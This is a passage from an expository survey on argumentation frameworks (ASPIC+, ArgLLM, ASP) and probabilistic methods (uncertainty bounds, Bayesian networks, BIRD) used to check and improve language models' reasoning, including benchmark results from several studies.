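The program builds one argument that John is married and extends it to show that he has a wife. It builds another that he is a bachelor and extends it to show that he has no wife. In the original ASPIC system, only the two extended arguments attack each other, because only their conclusions are a statement and its negation. The program treats "married" and "bachelor" as unrelated symbols. Nothing attacks the shorter arguments, so the grounded extension contains both, and the program accepts that John is both married and a bachelor.

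Caminada and Amgoud proposed three conditions, which they call rationality postulates, to exclude such results:

- **Direct consistency:** The accepted conclusions never include a statement and its negation.
- **Closure:** If the accepted conclusions satisfy the conditions of a strict rule, they include its conclusion too.
- **Indirect consistency:** Applying the strict rules to the accepted conclusions never produces a contradiction.

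The example satisfies direct consistency but not closure, because the system accepts that John is married without accepting that he has a wife. It also violates indirect consistency, since a user who applied the strict rules by hand would conclude that John both has and does not have a wife.

Caminada and Amgoud show that changing the definition of an attack does not solve the problem. Donald Nute's defeasible logic gives essentially the same bad result for John. Prakken and Sartor's system handles the John example correctly by extending arguments with strict rules before comparing them, but it fails on an example where two accepted conclusions jointly contradict a fact. García and Simari's system handles both examples but fails when four conclusions together cause the contradiction.

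The problem arises because the rules run in only one direction. The rule "married people have wives" should also let us infer that someone with no wife is not married, so Caminada and Amgoud add reversed versions of such rules, called transpositions. The argument that John is a bachelor can then be extended to conclude that he has no wife and so is not married, which attacks the argument that he is married. The argument from the ring can be extended in the same way to attack the argument that he is a bachelor. The grounded extension now contains only the facts about the ring and the late nights.

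Transpositions are not enough for the preferred semantics. If arguments can also attack the conclusions of strict steps, "John is married" can attack "he is not married". The arguments that he is married and that he is a bachelor then defend themselves against the attacks that the transpositions create, and one preferred extension contains both. This is why ASPIC+ allows rebutting attacks only on the conclusions of defeasible rules. The restriction also needs the transpositions, because without them John's example would have no attacks at all, and the system would accept both that he has a wife and that he doesn't.

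Adding every consequence of the strict rules in classical logic would allow too much, because it would include the rule that anything follows from a contradiction. A program could then combine the two arguments about Nixon into an argument against any claim, such as a weather forecast.

Modgil and Prakken prove that the postulates hold in ASPIC+ if the system meets a few conditions. The program must add all the transpositions, and the axioms must be consistent with one another under the strict rules. The strength ordering must be reasonable, which means, for example, that an argument with no fallible parts outranks every argument that has some. The last-link and weakest-link orderings are both reasonable in this sense.

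If a translator entered ARc's two refund rules as strict rules and the customer's facts as axioms, the result would break the condition on axioms. Moving to an argumentation framework therefore doesn't solve the problem if the translator wrongly treats a general rule as having no exceptions.

The postulates are also a low standard, because a system that accepted only the axioms and what strictly follows from them would satisfy all three but never conclude that Tux flies.

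### What the translation step still has to supply

To use ASPIC+, someone has to classify each rule as strict or defeasible. Caminada gives the example of a rule that a firm cannot buy product Z if it buys X and Y, given its current budget. The firm could steal Z, but nobody at a budget meeting would consider that. He suggests treating a rule as strict if its exceptions fall outside the subject under discussion. The test is sensible, but a language model that has read only the first page of a refund policy may not know which exceptions appear on later pages.

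The translation step also determines which arguments exist. Modgil and Prakken discuss an expert who argues that a violin is a Stradivarius and therefore expensive, and a three-year-old who says that it is not a Stradivarius. Suppose the translator records one argument for each. The child's argument attacks the expert's, but the attack fails because the expert is more reliable. The expert's conclusion is about the price, so it doesn't attack the child's claim. If only successful attacks, called defeats, count as conflicts, the program accepts both arguments, although they contradict each other. Recording the expert's first step, that the violin is a Stradivarius, as a separate argument solves this, because that argument defeats the child's. A model that extracts one argument per speaker or paragraph can easily make this mistake.

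Each attack also needs a direction. If the ring-road argument and the forecast that traffic in Leeds will fall attack each other, and nobody knows about the cancelled scheme, the grounded extension is empty. If only the ring-road argument attacks, and the cancelled scheme is still unknown, the grounded extension contains the ring-road argument. If the writer meant only that the road will draw some extra cars, which the buses may more than offset, neither argument attacks the other and a reader can accept both.

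*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) automates these choices for fact-checking. In one of its methods, a language model labels pairs of retrieved passages as supporting each other, contradicting each other or neither. Another model gives each passage a credibility score. If two passages contradict each other, the one with the higher score attacks the other. A program then computes the grounded extension.

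A tie produces no attack, so if two contradictory passages have the same score and nothing else attacks them, the grounded extension contains both. If one passage scores 0.71 and the other 0.70, the extension excludes the second unless a third passage defeats the first. To limit these problems, Han and colleagues give the final model all the passages and their scores, along with a list of the passages the program accepted.

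Priorities between rules are often the hardest part to obtain. A program can sometimes derive them by preferring the more specific rule, such as a rule about penguins over one about birds. But ARc's denied-boarding rule has only one condition, and nothing in its wording makes it a special case of the no-travel rule. To recognize it as one, a program would need the background fact that anyone denied boarding has missed a flight that operated.

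People can at least review these decisions without reading formulas. An airline's staff can confirm that the denied-boarding clause takes precedence over the no-travel clause, and their answer applies to every later customer. Nobody has that authority over whether a wider ring road outweighs more buses, so two careful readers of the same article about Leeds may enter different priorities and get different grounded extensions.

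## Do argumentation frameworks make language models' reasoning more reliable?

So far, argumentation frameworks have helped language models a little in some tests and made them worse in others. In the refund and ring road examples, people chose the arguments, attacks and priorities. In the systems described here, a language model chooses most of them, so the result depends on how well it chooses.

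Han and colleagues divide the work into four stages:

1. **Build:** write or extract the arguments and record which ones attack or support which.
2. **Rate:** give the arguments scores, or rank them.
3. **Compute:** work out which arguments are acceptable, or how strong each one is.
4. **Decide:** turn the result into an answer, using either a fixed rule or a language model.

A program carries out the third stage exactly. The first two usually rely on a model, and sometimes the last one does too.

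### Scoring a claim with numbers

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) describe a system, ArgLLM, in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*. A language model writes arguments for and against a claim, and sometimes further arguments for and against those. It gives each argument a starting score between 0 and 1. A program then computes final scores, starting with the arguments that nothing attacks or supports and ending with the claim. An objection can weaken an argument without defeating it, whereas the grounded extension either includes an argument or leaves it out.

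The program combines an argument's attackers into one number, a, and its supporters into another, s. Attackers with scores a₁ and a₂ combine to 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂), and supporters combine in the same way. If the argument's starting score is b, its final score is:

- b + (1 − b)(s − a) if the supporters are stronger
- b − b(a − s) if the attackers are stronger
- b if they are equal

ArgLLM labels a claim true if the claim's final score is above 0.5. Suppose the claim is "Car traffic will fall in Leeds" and its starting score is 0.5. The supporting argument is that Leeds has expanded its bus network, and the attacking argument is that its ring road is getting wider.

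| Support | Attack | Calculation | Final score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.6 | True |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.05 | 0.475 | False |
| 0.8 | 0.85, cut to 0.51 by a counterargument at 0.4 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.29 | 0.645 | True |
| Two arguments at 0.6, combined to 0.84 | 0.8 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.04 | 0.52 | True |

Raising the attacker's score from 0.6 to 0.85 flips the verdict, and the model supplied both arguments and every starting score. The formula also counts the two supporting arguments in the last row as separate reasons even if they make the same point in different words, so a repeated point can outweigh a stronger objection.

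Freedman and colleagues illustrate ArgLLM with the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The supporting argument, scored 0.85, is that his works were once controversial. The attacking argument, scored 0.70, begins "Without access to precise historical records". Neither has much to do with whether Spain banned the books. The claim's final score is 0.75, so the verdict is "true", although the same model answered "false" when asked directly. The scoring formula implies that the claim started at about 0.7, so it would have passed the threshold for "true" without any arguments.

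Freedman and colleagues accept that an argument's strength is subjective, so they judge the scores by whether the final answers are right. On three sets of claims adapted from question-answering tests, ArgLLM performed about as well as answering directly or step by step. But rating arguments seems to be hard for language models. Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 46 argumentation tasks in *ArgBench*, and of the five skills measured, the models were weakest at judging the quality of arguments. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI has since replaced, had the best average F1 score for that skill, at 0.477.

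### Predicting who wins a debate

Han and colleagues tested ArgLLM on 2,186 yes-or-no questions about the outcomes of debates from six collections. The questions included whether a reply changed an online poster's mind, which side of a public debate gained more support, and whether the petitioner won a Supreme Court case. They used the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash with its reasoning mode off.

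| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek, direct answer | 74.38% |
| DeepSeek, step by step | 75.62% |
| DeepSeek, most common of five answers | 76.44% |
| Decision model, direct answer | 76.99% |
| ArgLLM, one level of arguments | 65.69% |
| ArgLLM, two levels of arguments | 64.64% |
| Han and colleagues' method, one level | 78.32% |
| Han and colleagues' method, two levels | 78.41% |

Han and colleagues' method, Qnt-Arg, uses the same formula as ArgLLM but different inputs. DeepSeek writes arguments from the viewpoint of each speaker in the debate, then rates each argument separately from its link to the point it supports or attacks. The claim's starting score comes from the decision model, Perplexity Decider, a commercial system that returns a score for each possible answer instead of text.

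Much of the improvement comes from that starting score. When Han and colleagues replaced it with a neutral 0.5, accuracy fell to 74.75%, about the same as DeepSeek's direct answers. When they kept the starting score but rated each argument and its link together, accuracy was 76.72%. With both changes, accuracy was 72.37%. The full method beat the decision model alone by 1.42 percentage points, or about 31 of the 2,186 questions.

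The formula also helped. DeepSeek was right 75.07% of the time when it judged the outcome itself from the same arguments, links, ratings and starting score, 3.34 points below the formula's accuracy. The method helped most when the decision model was unsure. When it was at least 80% confident, adding the arguments corrected 25 errors and introduced 33.

This test may have put ArgLLM at a disadvantage, because Freedman and colleagues built ArgLLM to judge whether claims are true, and it doesn't track who said what in a debate. The test also measures which side people found persuasive, and bad arguments can persuade people, so a high score doesn't show that a system recognizes good ones.

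### Checking facts against conflicting sources

Han and colleagues' fact-checking method, Qlt-Arg, identifies for DeepSeek which retrieved passages are in the grounded extension. They compared it with DeepSeek reading the passages on its own and with ArgRAG, an earlier system that computes a score for the claim from the passages. The table shows accuracy with ten passages per question.

| Method | CONFACT | AVeriTeC | DeepFact-Bench |
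|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek with the passages | 78.23% | 78.00% | 83.00% |
| ArgRAG | 68.69% | 62.31% | 79.50% |
| Qlt-Arg on every question | 80.33% | 77.89% | 82.00% |
| Qlt-Arg only when the program rejects a passage | 78.40% | 80.50% | 84.00% |

One question was whether a very spicy pepper burned a hole through a man's esophagus. A CNET headline described a burn, but the article attributed the tear in his esophagus to vomiting. Given only the passages, DeepSeek answered "yes". A decision model rated the article's text 0.62 and the headline 0.40, so the text attacked the headline and the program rejected it. DeepSeek then correctly answered "no".

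The program accepted every passage in 73% of the questions in CONFACT, 82% in AVeriTeC and 94% in DeepFact-Bench. On those questions, its list of accepted passages couldn't help DeepSeek choose between them. Han and colleagues therefore tried using Qlt-Arg only when the program rejected something. This version beat DeepSeek with the passages in all six settings they tried, by 0.17 to 3.08 points. But they chose the rule after analyzing results on the same benchmarks, so the gains may be smaller on new questions.

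Their ablation on CONFACT also shows that the list of accepted passages does not help by itself. DeepSeek scored 80.33% with both the list and the credibility scores, 78.52% with only the scores, 76.72% with only the list, and 78.23% with neither.

### Writing rules that have exceptions

A language model can also extract rules from a text and leave a program to resolve conflicts between them, as in LLM-ASPIC+, a system by Fang and colleagues. According to Han and colleagues, the system extracts preferences between rules and uses the grounded extension to guide the language model's final answer. For the passenger denied boarding, the language model would have to find both refund rules and recognize which one has priority.

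Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, had language models write programs in answer set programming (ASP), a logic with built-in support for exceptions. In ASP, the no-travel rule could be:

noRefund(X) ← operated(X), didNotTravel(X), not deniedBoarding(X)

Here "not" means that the program cannot derive deniedBoarding(X). The rule therefore applies by default and stops applying once a customer says that the airline denied her boarding.

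An ASP program can have several answer sets, which are alternative sets of conclusions, like the two preferred extensions in the Nixon example. Skeptical questions are about what is true in every answer set, and credulous ones are about what is true in at least one.

In Ishay and Lee's system, a language model writes the program, an ASP solver runs it, and the model reads the output and either accepts it or revises the program. They tested five models, all now superseded, with and without a short guide to ASP. They also tested the models writing formulas for an SMT solver, without a guide. The table shows average accuracy on two benchmarks that involve exceptions and conflicting rules.

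| Benchmark | Model alone | ASP with guide | ASP without guide | SMT without guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiLogicNMR, skeptical | 59.0% | 90.5% | 92.9% | 35.8% |
| MultiLogicNMR, credulous | 52.9% | 81.0% | 84.3% | 35.0% |
| BoardgameQA | 84.7% | 82.4% | 82.1% | 60.1% |

On MultiLogicNMR, where guessing would score 33.3%, the system using SMT answered "unknown" to 94.5% of the skeptical questions, because the solver does not treat unmentioned exceptions as absent. So the choice of logic matters a lot when a text contains general rules with exceptions.

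ASP did not help on BoardgameQA. Ishay and Lee suggest that its questions are easier for a model to answer directly because they state the priorities between rules explicitly. The models may also have seen this 2023 benchmark in training.

The models sometimes accepted wrong answers. Across all the tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 989 answers, of which 50 were wrong. DeepSeek V3, the weakest of the five models, accepted 667, of which 249 were wrong. Revision mostly fixed syntax errors, as it did in Logic-LM. On a set of logic puzzles, it reduced the number of programs that would not compile from 360 to 18, but the number that ran and gave a wrong answer rose from 117 to 127.

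### Can a model do the program's job?

If language models could work out which arguments survive, there would be less need for a separate program to do so. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,440 items based on ASPIC+, and a program checks every answer. Its 12 tasks include working out which claims are acceptable, finding why a claim fails, predicting what changes when new information arrives, and adding a counterargument that defeats a claim.

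The table gives the share of items each model got completely right at its best setting, and its scores on the simplest and most complex thirds of the items.

| Model | All items | Simplest third | Most complex third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% | 88.1% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.9% | 76.7% | 49.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.0% | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 39.3% | 58.8% | 26.2% |
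| GPT-OSS 120B | 29.0% | 45.2% | 16.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.3% | 42.3% | 16.7% |

The tests did not include Claude or OpenAI's commercial models. Models often got most of an answer right. On the task of deciding which claims are acceptable, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 89.7 out of 100 with partial credit but got only 34.2% of the items completely right. A single error can matter a lot, because it may be in the conclusion that the reader cares about. Programs don't make such errors, and a second, independently written program agreed with ArgGYM's on every acceptability result.

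Deveci and colleagues also used the checking program to train a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, by rewarding it for correct answers. On 1,440 new items, its success rate rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. The gain was much larger on the six tasks that involve changing a set of arguments to get a particular result (24.4% to 80.0%) than on the other six, which mostly involve analyzing a set of arguments (16.4% to 26.6%).

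Little of this carried over to tests in ordinary English. Accuracy on BoardgameQA rose 1.1 points from 92.8%. Belief-R tests whether a model revises a conclusion when new evidence calls for it, and the model almost never did so before or after training. These results come from a single training run.

Only one of ArgGYM's tasks requires the model to translate text into formal rules. The model reads a description in controlled English, which restricts wording, and writes the premises and rules in ASPIC+. A program then checks whether the result behaves like the intended set of rules. This task is much easier than translating real prose, because each description has one intended translation.

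### Finding arguments and attacks in real text

Argument mining means finding the arguments in a text and working out how they are related. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this with GPT models. The system identifies the relevant statements and the main conclusion, then looks for statements that support or attack the conclusion, statements that support or attack those, and so on.

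It found the main conclusion in 92.5% of 42 short textbook arguments, which averaged 332 characters. It linked statements correctly 80.6% of the time, counting only arguments where at least two of its statements matched the textbook's.

Real texts were much harder. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for medical abstracts and student essays. The last column shows how well the system linked statements when it received the correct statements.

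| Text | Finding statements | Linking them | Linking the correct statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | 59.7 | 20.8 | 51.5 |
| Student essays | 33.0 | 0.4 | 22.9 |

The first two columns partly reflect strict scoring, which counted a statement only if it matched the reference word for word. Strict scoring doesn't explain the last column, where the system had the right statements and still linked them poorly in the essays. An earlier system trained on such data scored 85.2 for finding statements in the essays and 55.7 for linking them. Pirozelli and colleagues also noticed that their system's graphs varied considerably between runs.

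Ajjour and colleagues found similar difficulties. GPT-4.1 had the best average F1 score on their argument-mining tasks, 0.597, but scored only 0.212 on marking the argumentative passages in online discussions. Newer models may do better.

These errors matter because a single missing attack, such as the one from the cancelled road scheme in Leeds, can reverse the program's verdict.

Asking another model to check the argument graph helps with some errors. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) introduced mistakes, such as a missing field or a circular chain of support, into human-made argument graphs of 112 short texts. Gemini 3.7 Flash found at least 96% of each kind of mistake, but it also objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs and sometimes changed its verdict when shown the same graph again. A simple program found all the mistakes, made no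 false objections and took about a millisecond per graph.

Bąba and Chudziak recommend using programs for everything they can check and models for the rest. They also suggest checking whether a text's main claim survives the attacks in its argument graph and sending the graph for review if it doesn't, but they have not yet tested this step. A model or a person must still judge the most important question, whether one statement really attacks another. Bąba and Chudziak point out that systems like ArgLLM never check the starting scores or whether each link is correctly labeled as an attack or a support.

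### Is the graph useful even if accuracy doesn't improve?

Freedman and colleagues argue that ArgLLM is valuable even when it is no more accurate than a direct answer, because people can see how it reached its verdict and challenge it. Its verdict follows from the arguments and scores in the graph, whereas a language model's prose explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. A user who knows that the council cancelled the road scheme can add that as a counterargument, and the formula will lower the score of the ring-road argument, but telling a chatbot the same thing might not change its answer.

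This advantage has limits. The graph shows how the program got from the scores to the verdict, but not why the model gave the ring-road argument 0.85. Users can also change a score until they get the verdict they want. Freedman and colleagues prove that certain changes to the graph affect the result, but not that people will find the right changes.

The value of an inspectable graph also depends on how many errors the method adds. In Han and colleagues' debate tests, ArgLLM with one level of arguments gave about 190 more wrong answers than DeepSeek answering directly. People reviewing its graphs would have to correct that many answers, without introducing new errors, to match DeepSeek.

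Han and colleagues' more accurate methods lose some of this transparency. Qnt-Arg gets much of its accuracy from a starting score that the decision model outputs without an explanation. In Qlt-Arg, DeepSeek makes the final decision and doesn't have to follow the program's list of accepted passages. With either method, a user can inspect the graph and still not learn why the system gave its answer.

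Inspecting a graph is most worthwhile when people can reuse their corrections. An ArgLLM graph covers a single claim, so correcting it doesn't help with the next claim. Han and colleagues mention a newer system, ArgEval, that builds reusable graphs from policy documents. People could correct such a graph once and reuse it, as they can with ARc's rule model.

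## Can an argument be checked by calculating probabilities?

A valid argument can have ten premises that are each 95% likely and a conclusion that is only 50% likely. The refutation test can't detect this because it only considers situations in which every premise is true. ArgLLM's scores can't either, because they range from 0 to 1 but don't have to obey the rules of probability. If someone can supply probabilities for the premises, those rules limit how unlikely the conclusion of a valid argument can be.

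### How much certainty an argument can lose

A statement's uncertainty is the probability that it is false. The philosopher Ernest Adams built a probability logic around the result that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits the original proof to Suppes in 1966. The result holds because a valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise, and the probability of that can't exceed the sum of the premises' uncertainties.

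If a valid argument has ten premises, each with a probability of 0.95, their uncertainties of 0.05 add up to 0.5, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.5. With twenty such premises, the guaranteed minimum is zero.

The minimum is the worst case, where no two premises are ever false together and the conclusion is false whenever any premise is false. This can happen whenever the premises are consistent and the argument needs all of them. If the ten premises are independent, they are all true with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, and the conclusion is at least that likely. It may be more likely, because it can be true for reasons the argument doesn't mention. For example, traffic may fall in Leeds because a large employer closed.

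Adams and Levine connect the result to the lottery paradox. Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one will win. For each ticket, the claim that it will lose has a probability of 0.999. Together these claims imply that no ticket will win, which is certainly false. Their uncertainties add up to 1, so the conclusion's guaranteed minimum probability is again zero. If each premise is nearly certain, it takes many premises to lose this much certainty.

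Premises that the argument doesn't need make the guarantee look worse than it is. Take these four, with their probabilities:

- The clinic is open today (0.95).
- Ana, a doctor, is on duty there (0.8).
- Ben, another doctor, is on duty there (0.8).
- The car park is full (0.6).

The conclusion is that the clinic is open with at least one doctor on duty. The uncertainties of the four premises add up to 0.85, so the conclusion's probability is guaranteed to be at least 0.15. Leaving out the premise about the car park raises this minimum to 0.55. Adams and Levine proved a refined version that also takes into account that either doctor is enough. It counts only half the uncertainty of the premises about Ana and Ben, which raises the minimum to 0.75.

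Deleting unused premises, as GAAR's solver does, raises the conclusion's guaranteed minimum probability. Adding unstated premises lowers this minimum, and a connecting conditional with a probability of 0.6 reduces it by 0.4 on its own.

Some argumentation theorists, including Douglas Walton, prefer Theophrastus' rule, under which the conclusion of a chain of deductive steps is no weaker than the weakest link. By that rule, if ten premises each had a probability of 0.95, their conclusion would have a probability of at least 0.95. *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) notes that probability theory can't guarantee this. In a large lottery with one guaranteed winner, each ticket will probably lose, but the conclusion that every ticket will lose is false, so a checker should not assume the rule holds.

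### Calculating a range

Adams's result gives only a minimum for the probability of an argument's conclusion. In 1986 Nils Nilsson described a probabilistic logic that also gives a maximum. Suppose that "Leeds will expand its bus network" and "If Leeds expands its bus network, car traffic will fall there" each have a probability of 0.9, and that "if" is the material conditional. The probability that car traffic will fall in Leeds is then between 0.8 and 0.9.

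| Leeds expands | Traffic falls | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.1, because the conditional is false only here |
| Yes | Yes | 0.8, the rest of the 0.9 |
| No | Yes | Between 0 and 0.1 |
| No | No | Whatever remains of that 0.1 |

The probability that traffic falls is therefore between 0.80 and 0.90. The premises don't narrow this range further because they don't cover what happens if Leeds leaves its network unchanged.

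Other arguments do give an exact answer. If "Ana or Ben signed" has a probability of 0.9 and "If Ana signed, Ben signed" has a probability of 0.8, then the probability that neither signed is 0.1, and the probability that Ana signed but Ben didn't is 0.2. These are the only two cases in which Ben didn't sign, so the probability that he signed is 0.7.

For longer arguments, a program can use linear programming, a method for finding the largest and smallest values of a quantity under constraints. The program treats the probability of each row as an unknown. This also works when the user knows only a range for each premise's probability. However, the number of rows doubles with each added basic statement and passes a million at twenty statements. Programs can save time by applying simple inequalities to a few statements at once, but *Belief Maintenance in Bayesian Networks* (2013) reports that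 the resulting ranges are too wide and include impossible values.

### Which "if" gets the number?

Someone who says that "If Leeds expands, traffic will fall" is 90% likely probably means that traffic would fall in 90% of the cases in which Leeds expands. This is a conditional probability, which ignores the cases in which Leeds does not expand. *Probability Logic* (Pfeifer, 2019) gives the resulting range for the conclusion. If the probability that Leeds expands is x and the conditional probability is y, the probability that traffic will fall lies between xy and xy + 1 − x. When x and y are both 0.9, the range is 0.81 to 0.91.

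The two readings give nearly the same probability here, but they can differ widely when the "if" part is unlikely. Suppose Leeds has only a 10% chance of expanding its network, and traffic would fall in 20% of those cases. The material conditional is false only if Leeds expands and traffic doesn't fall, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The formula therefore has a probability of 0.92, while the conditional probability is 0.2. If a translator asks a person how likely the conditional is and assigns the answer, 0.2, to the formula, the inputs are inconsistent. The formula is true whenever Leeds doesn't expand, so its probability must be at least 0.9.

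Pfeifer summarizes experiments on how people read "if". Participants learned the probabilities of all four combinations of two facts, such as whether a figure is square and whether it is red, and then judged how likely "If the figure is square, it is red" was. Most gave the conditional probability, a sizable minority gave the probability that both facts hold, and almost nobody gave the probability of the material conditional. In one series, some participants changed their answers, and by the end about 80% of responses matched the conditional probability.

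This reading also blocks some steps that a first-order solver accepts. A high probability that Tux flies given that he is a bird puts no limit on the probability that he flies given that he is a bird and a penguin. Chaining conditionals also fails, because the probabilities of B given A and of C given B can both be high while the probability of C given A is zero, as it could be for Hoover's treason. To get a useful range for the probability of C given A, the writer has to support a stronger second premise, about the probability of C given both A and B.

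### What a Bayesian network adds

A Bayesian network gives a single probability instead of a range, but it needs more information. *Probabilistic Linear Logic Programming with an Application to Bayesian Network Computations* (2026) defines it as a graph with no directed loops, whose nodes are uncertain quantities and whose arrows show which quantities depend directly on which others. Each node has a table giving its probability for every combination of values of its parents, the nodes with arrows pointing to it. If all the nodes are yes-or-no statements, each extra parent doubles the number of rows, so a node with ten parents needs 1,024 rows.

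Suppose a text says:

> The *Post* reports that the council has cancelled the ring-road scheme. The *Gazette* reports it too. So the council has probably cancelled it.

The network has a node for the cancellation, with an arrow to each newspaper's report. Before reading either report, the reader gives cancellation a probability of 0.2. Each paper would run the story with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. Each report is therefore four times as likely if the scheme has been cancelled as if it has not, and this ratio is called the likelihood ratio.

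The calculation is easiest in odds. A probability of 0.2 is odds of 1 to 4. The *Post*'s report multiplies the odds by 4, giving 1 to 1, and the *Gazette*'s multiplies them by 4 again, giving 4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.8.

If the *Gazette* copied its story from the *Post*, its report adds no evidence and the probability stays at 0.5. The network then needs an arrow from the *Post*'s report to the *Gazette*'s. If the *Gazette* copies half the time and otherwise checks for itself, its report is 1.5 times as likely if the scheme is dead as if it is not, and the probability is 0.6. All three networks fit the three sentences equally well. Writers rarely state whether their sources are independent, and a translator that draws no arrow between the two reports has assumed that they are.

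### Fallacies as weak evidence

In Hahn and Oaksford's account, an argument's strength depends on how probable the conclusion was before the evidence and how much more likely the evidence is if the conclusion is true than if it is false. They apply this to arguments from ignorance, such as "This drug is not toxic, because tests found no toxic effects."

Suppose a test detects 70% of toxic drugs and clears 95% of harmless ones, and half of the drugs tested are toxic. A positive result then makes it 93% likely that the drug is toxic, and a negative result makes it 76% likely that the drug is harmless. The argument from a negative result is weaker but still gives some support for its conclusion. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" has the same pattern but gives almost no support. Hahn and Oaksford attribute this to the poor tests available for ghosts and to people's low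 prior belief in them.

Calculating probabilities distinguishes between arguments that are traditionally all called fallacies. *A Bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) finds the same pattern in slippery slopes and circular arguments. Each type shares its structure with arguments that people widely accept, so the fault must lie in the content.

The strength of a slippery slope argument also depends on how bad the predicted outcome is. "Legalizing cannabis will lead to more heroin use" is a stronger argument against legalization than "Legalizing cannabis will lead to more people listening to reggae", even if the two outcomes are equally likely.

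The account also explains what is wrong with "R7 is safe, therefore R7 is safe". An argument can be judged by how probable its conclusion ends up or by how much it changes the reader's confidence in that conclusion. Someone who thought R7 was 30% likely to be safe still thinks so after reading this argument.

Two readers can agree on how strong an argument is and still reach different conclusions because they started with different probabilities. After a report with a likelihood ratio of 4, a reader who started at 0.2 moves to 0.5, and one who started at 0.5 moves to 0.8. Further evidence tends to bring them together, unless one of them started at exactly 0 or 1, since no evidence can move that reader. Readers may also disagree about how reliable the source is. Hahn, Harris and Corner argue in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that Bayesian methods can represent important aspects of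 a source's reliability, which traditional ways of evaluating arguments leave out.

Hahn and Oaksford have analyzed only some of the traditional fallacies, so they do not claim a complete theory. A harder problem for checking a text is that their account needs probabilities the text doesn't give. If the checker rates the tests highly enough, even the argument about ghosts becomes strong.

### Turning arguments into networks

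Researchers in law and AI have looked for ways to build at least part of a Bayesian network from an argument. Lawyers and doctors are often more comfortable with arguments than with networks, and the people who can build networks usually don't know the subject. *From Arguments to Constraints on a Bayesian Network* (Bex and Renooij) derives conditions that a network must meet to agree with a set of structured arguments, so that people can check a network against arguments about the same problem. *Capturing Critical Questions in Bayesian Network Fragments* (Timmer, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) relates argumentation schemes and their critical questions to small pieces of a network.

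In the footbridge argument, for example, such a piece could make "The engineer says that the bridge is safe" depend on whether the bridge is safe and on whether the builder is paying her.

| Builder pays her | Says "safe" if the bridge is safe | Says "safe" if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| No | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Yes | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Suppose the probability that the bridge is safe is 0.5 before she speaks. If nobody is paying her, her saying that it is safe raises the probability to 0.9. If the builder is paying her, the probability stays at 0.5. Learning about the payment therefore works like an undercutting attack in ASPIC+.

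This network needs six numbers: the four in the table, the prior probability that the bridge is safe, and the probability that the builder pays her. The argument gives none of them and implies only that an unpaid engineer is more likely to say "safe" about a safe bridge than about an unsafe one. Replacing 0.9 and 0.1 with 0.6 and 0.5 still satisfies that condition, but her statement then raises the probability that the bridge is safe to only 0.55.

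An argument also doesn't determine which way the arrows in a Bayesian network should point. "There's smoke, so presumably there's a fire" goes from smoke to fire, but fire causes smoke, and people usually draw a network's arrows from cause to effect. *Exploiting Causality in Constructing Bayesian Network Graphs from Legal Arguments* (Wieten, Bex and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses causal information in the arguments to build the whole graph automatically, though its method constrains only some of the probabilities. *Information graphs and their use for Bayesian network graph construction* (Wieten, Bex and colleagues, 2021) describes a later version and states the assumptions under which a program can build a first graph by itself. A person still has to decide what causes what, and the remaining probabilities must come from another source.

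*A framework to explain Bayesian models* describes a tool that works in the opposite direction, extracting arguments from a finished Bayesian network to explain its answer. This could help a lawyer or doctor who can't read the network's probability tables.

### Letting a language model build the network

BIRD (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) has a language model supply both the structure and the numbers for its probability calculation. One example is whether a government should build a charging station at a particular site.

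1. The model writes sentences describing situations that would favor each decision and summarizes them as factors, such as how accessible the site is, with possible values for each.
2. It classifies each value as supporting one decision, supporting the other, or neutral. These become starting probabilities of 75%, 25% and 50%.
3. The program picks 128 random combinations of values, and the model rates each on a seven-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The program turns the ratings into numbers and adjusts the starting probabilities to fit them.
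4. Given a real site, the model decides which values its description implies. The program treats all values of any unmentioned factor as equally likely and calculates the answer.

The program starts from even odds and multiplies by the odds for each factor. Two values at 75% have odds of 3 to 1 each, which gives 9 to 1, or 90%. If "near a highway" and "heavy passing traffic" are nearly the same fact, the right answer is closer to 75%. BIRD has the newspaper problem too, because it treats its factors as independent.

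Feng and colleagues tested the system's probabilities on 350 pairs of conditions. In each pair, both conditions favored the same outcome. Crowd workers had judged which condition favored it more, or whether the two were equal, and the probabilities had to match their judgments.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.333 |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 0.289 |
| GPT-4, choosing with both conditions in view | 0.540 |
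| BIRD with fixed 75/50/25 figures | 0.568 |
| BIRD with fitted figures | 0.588 |

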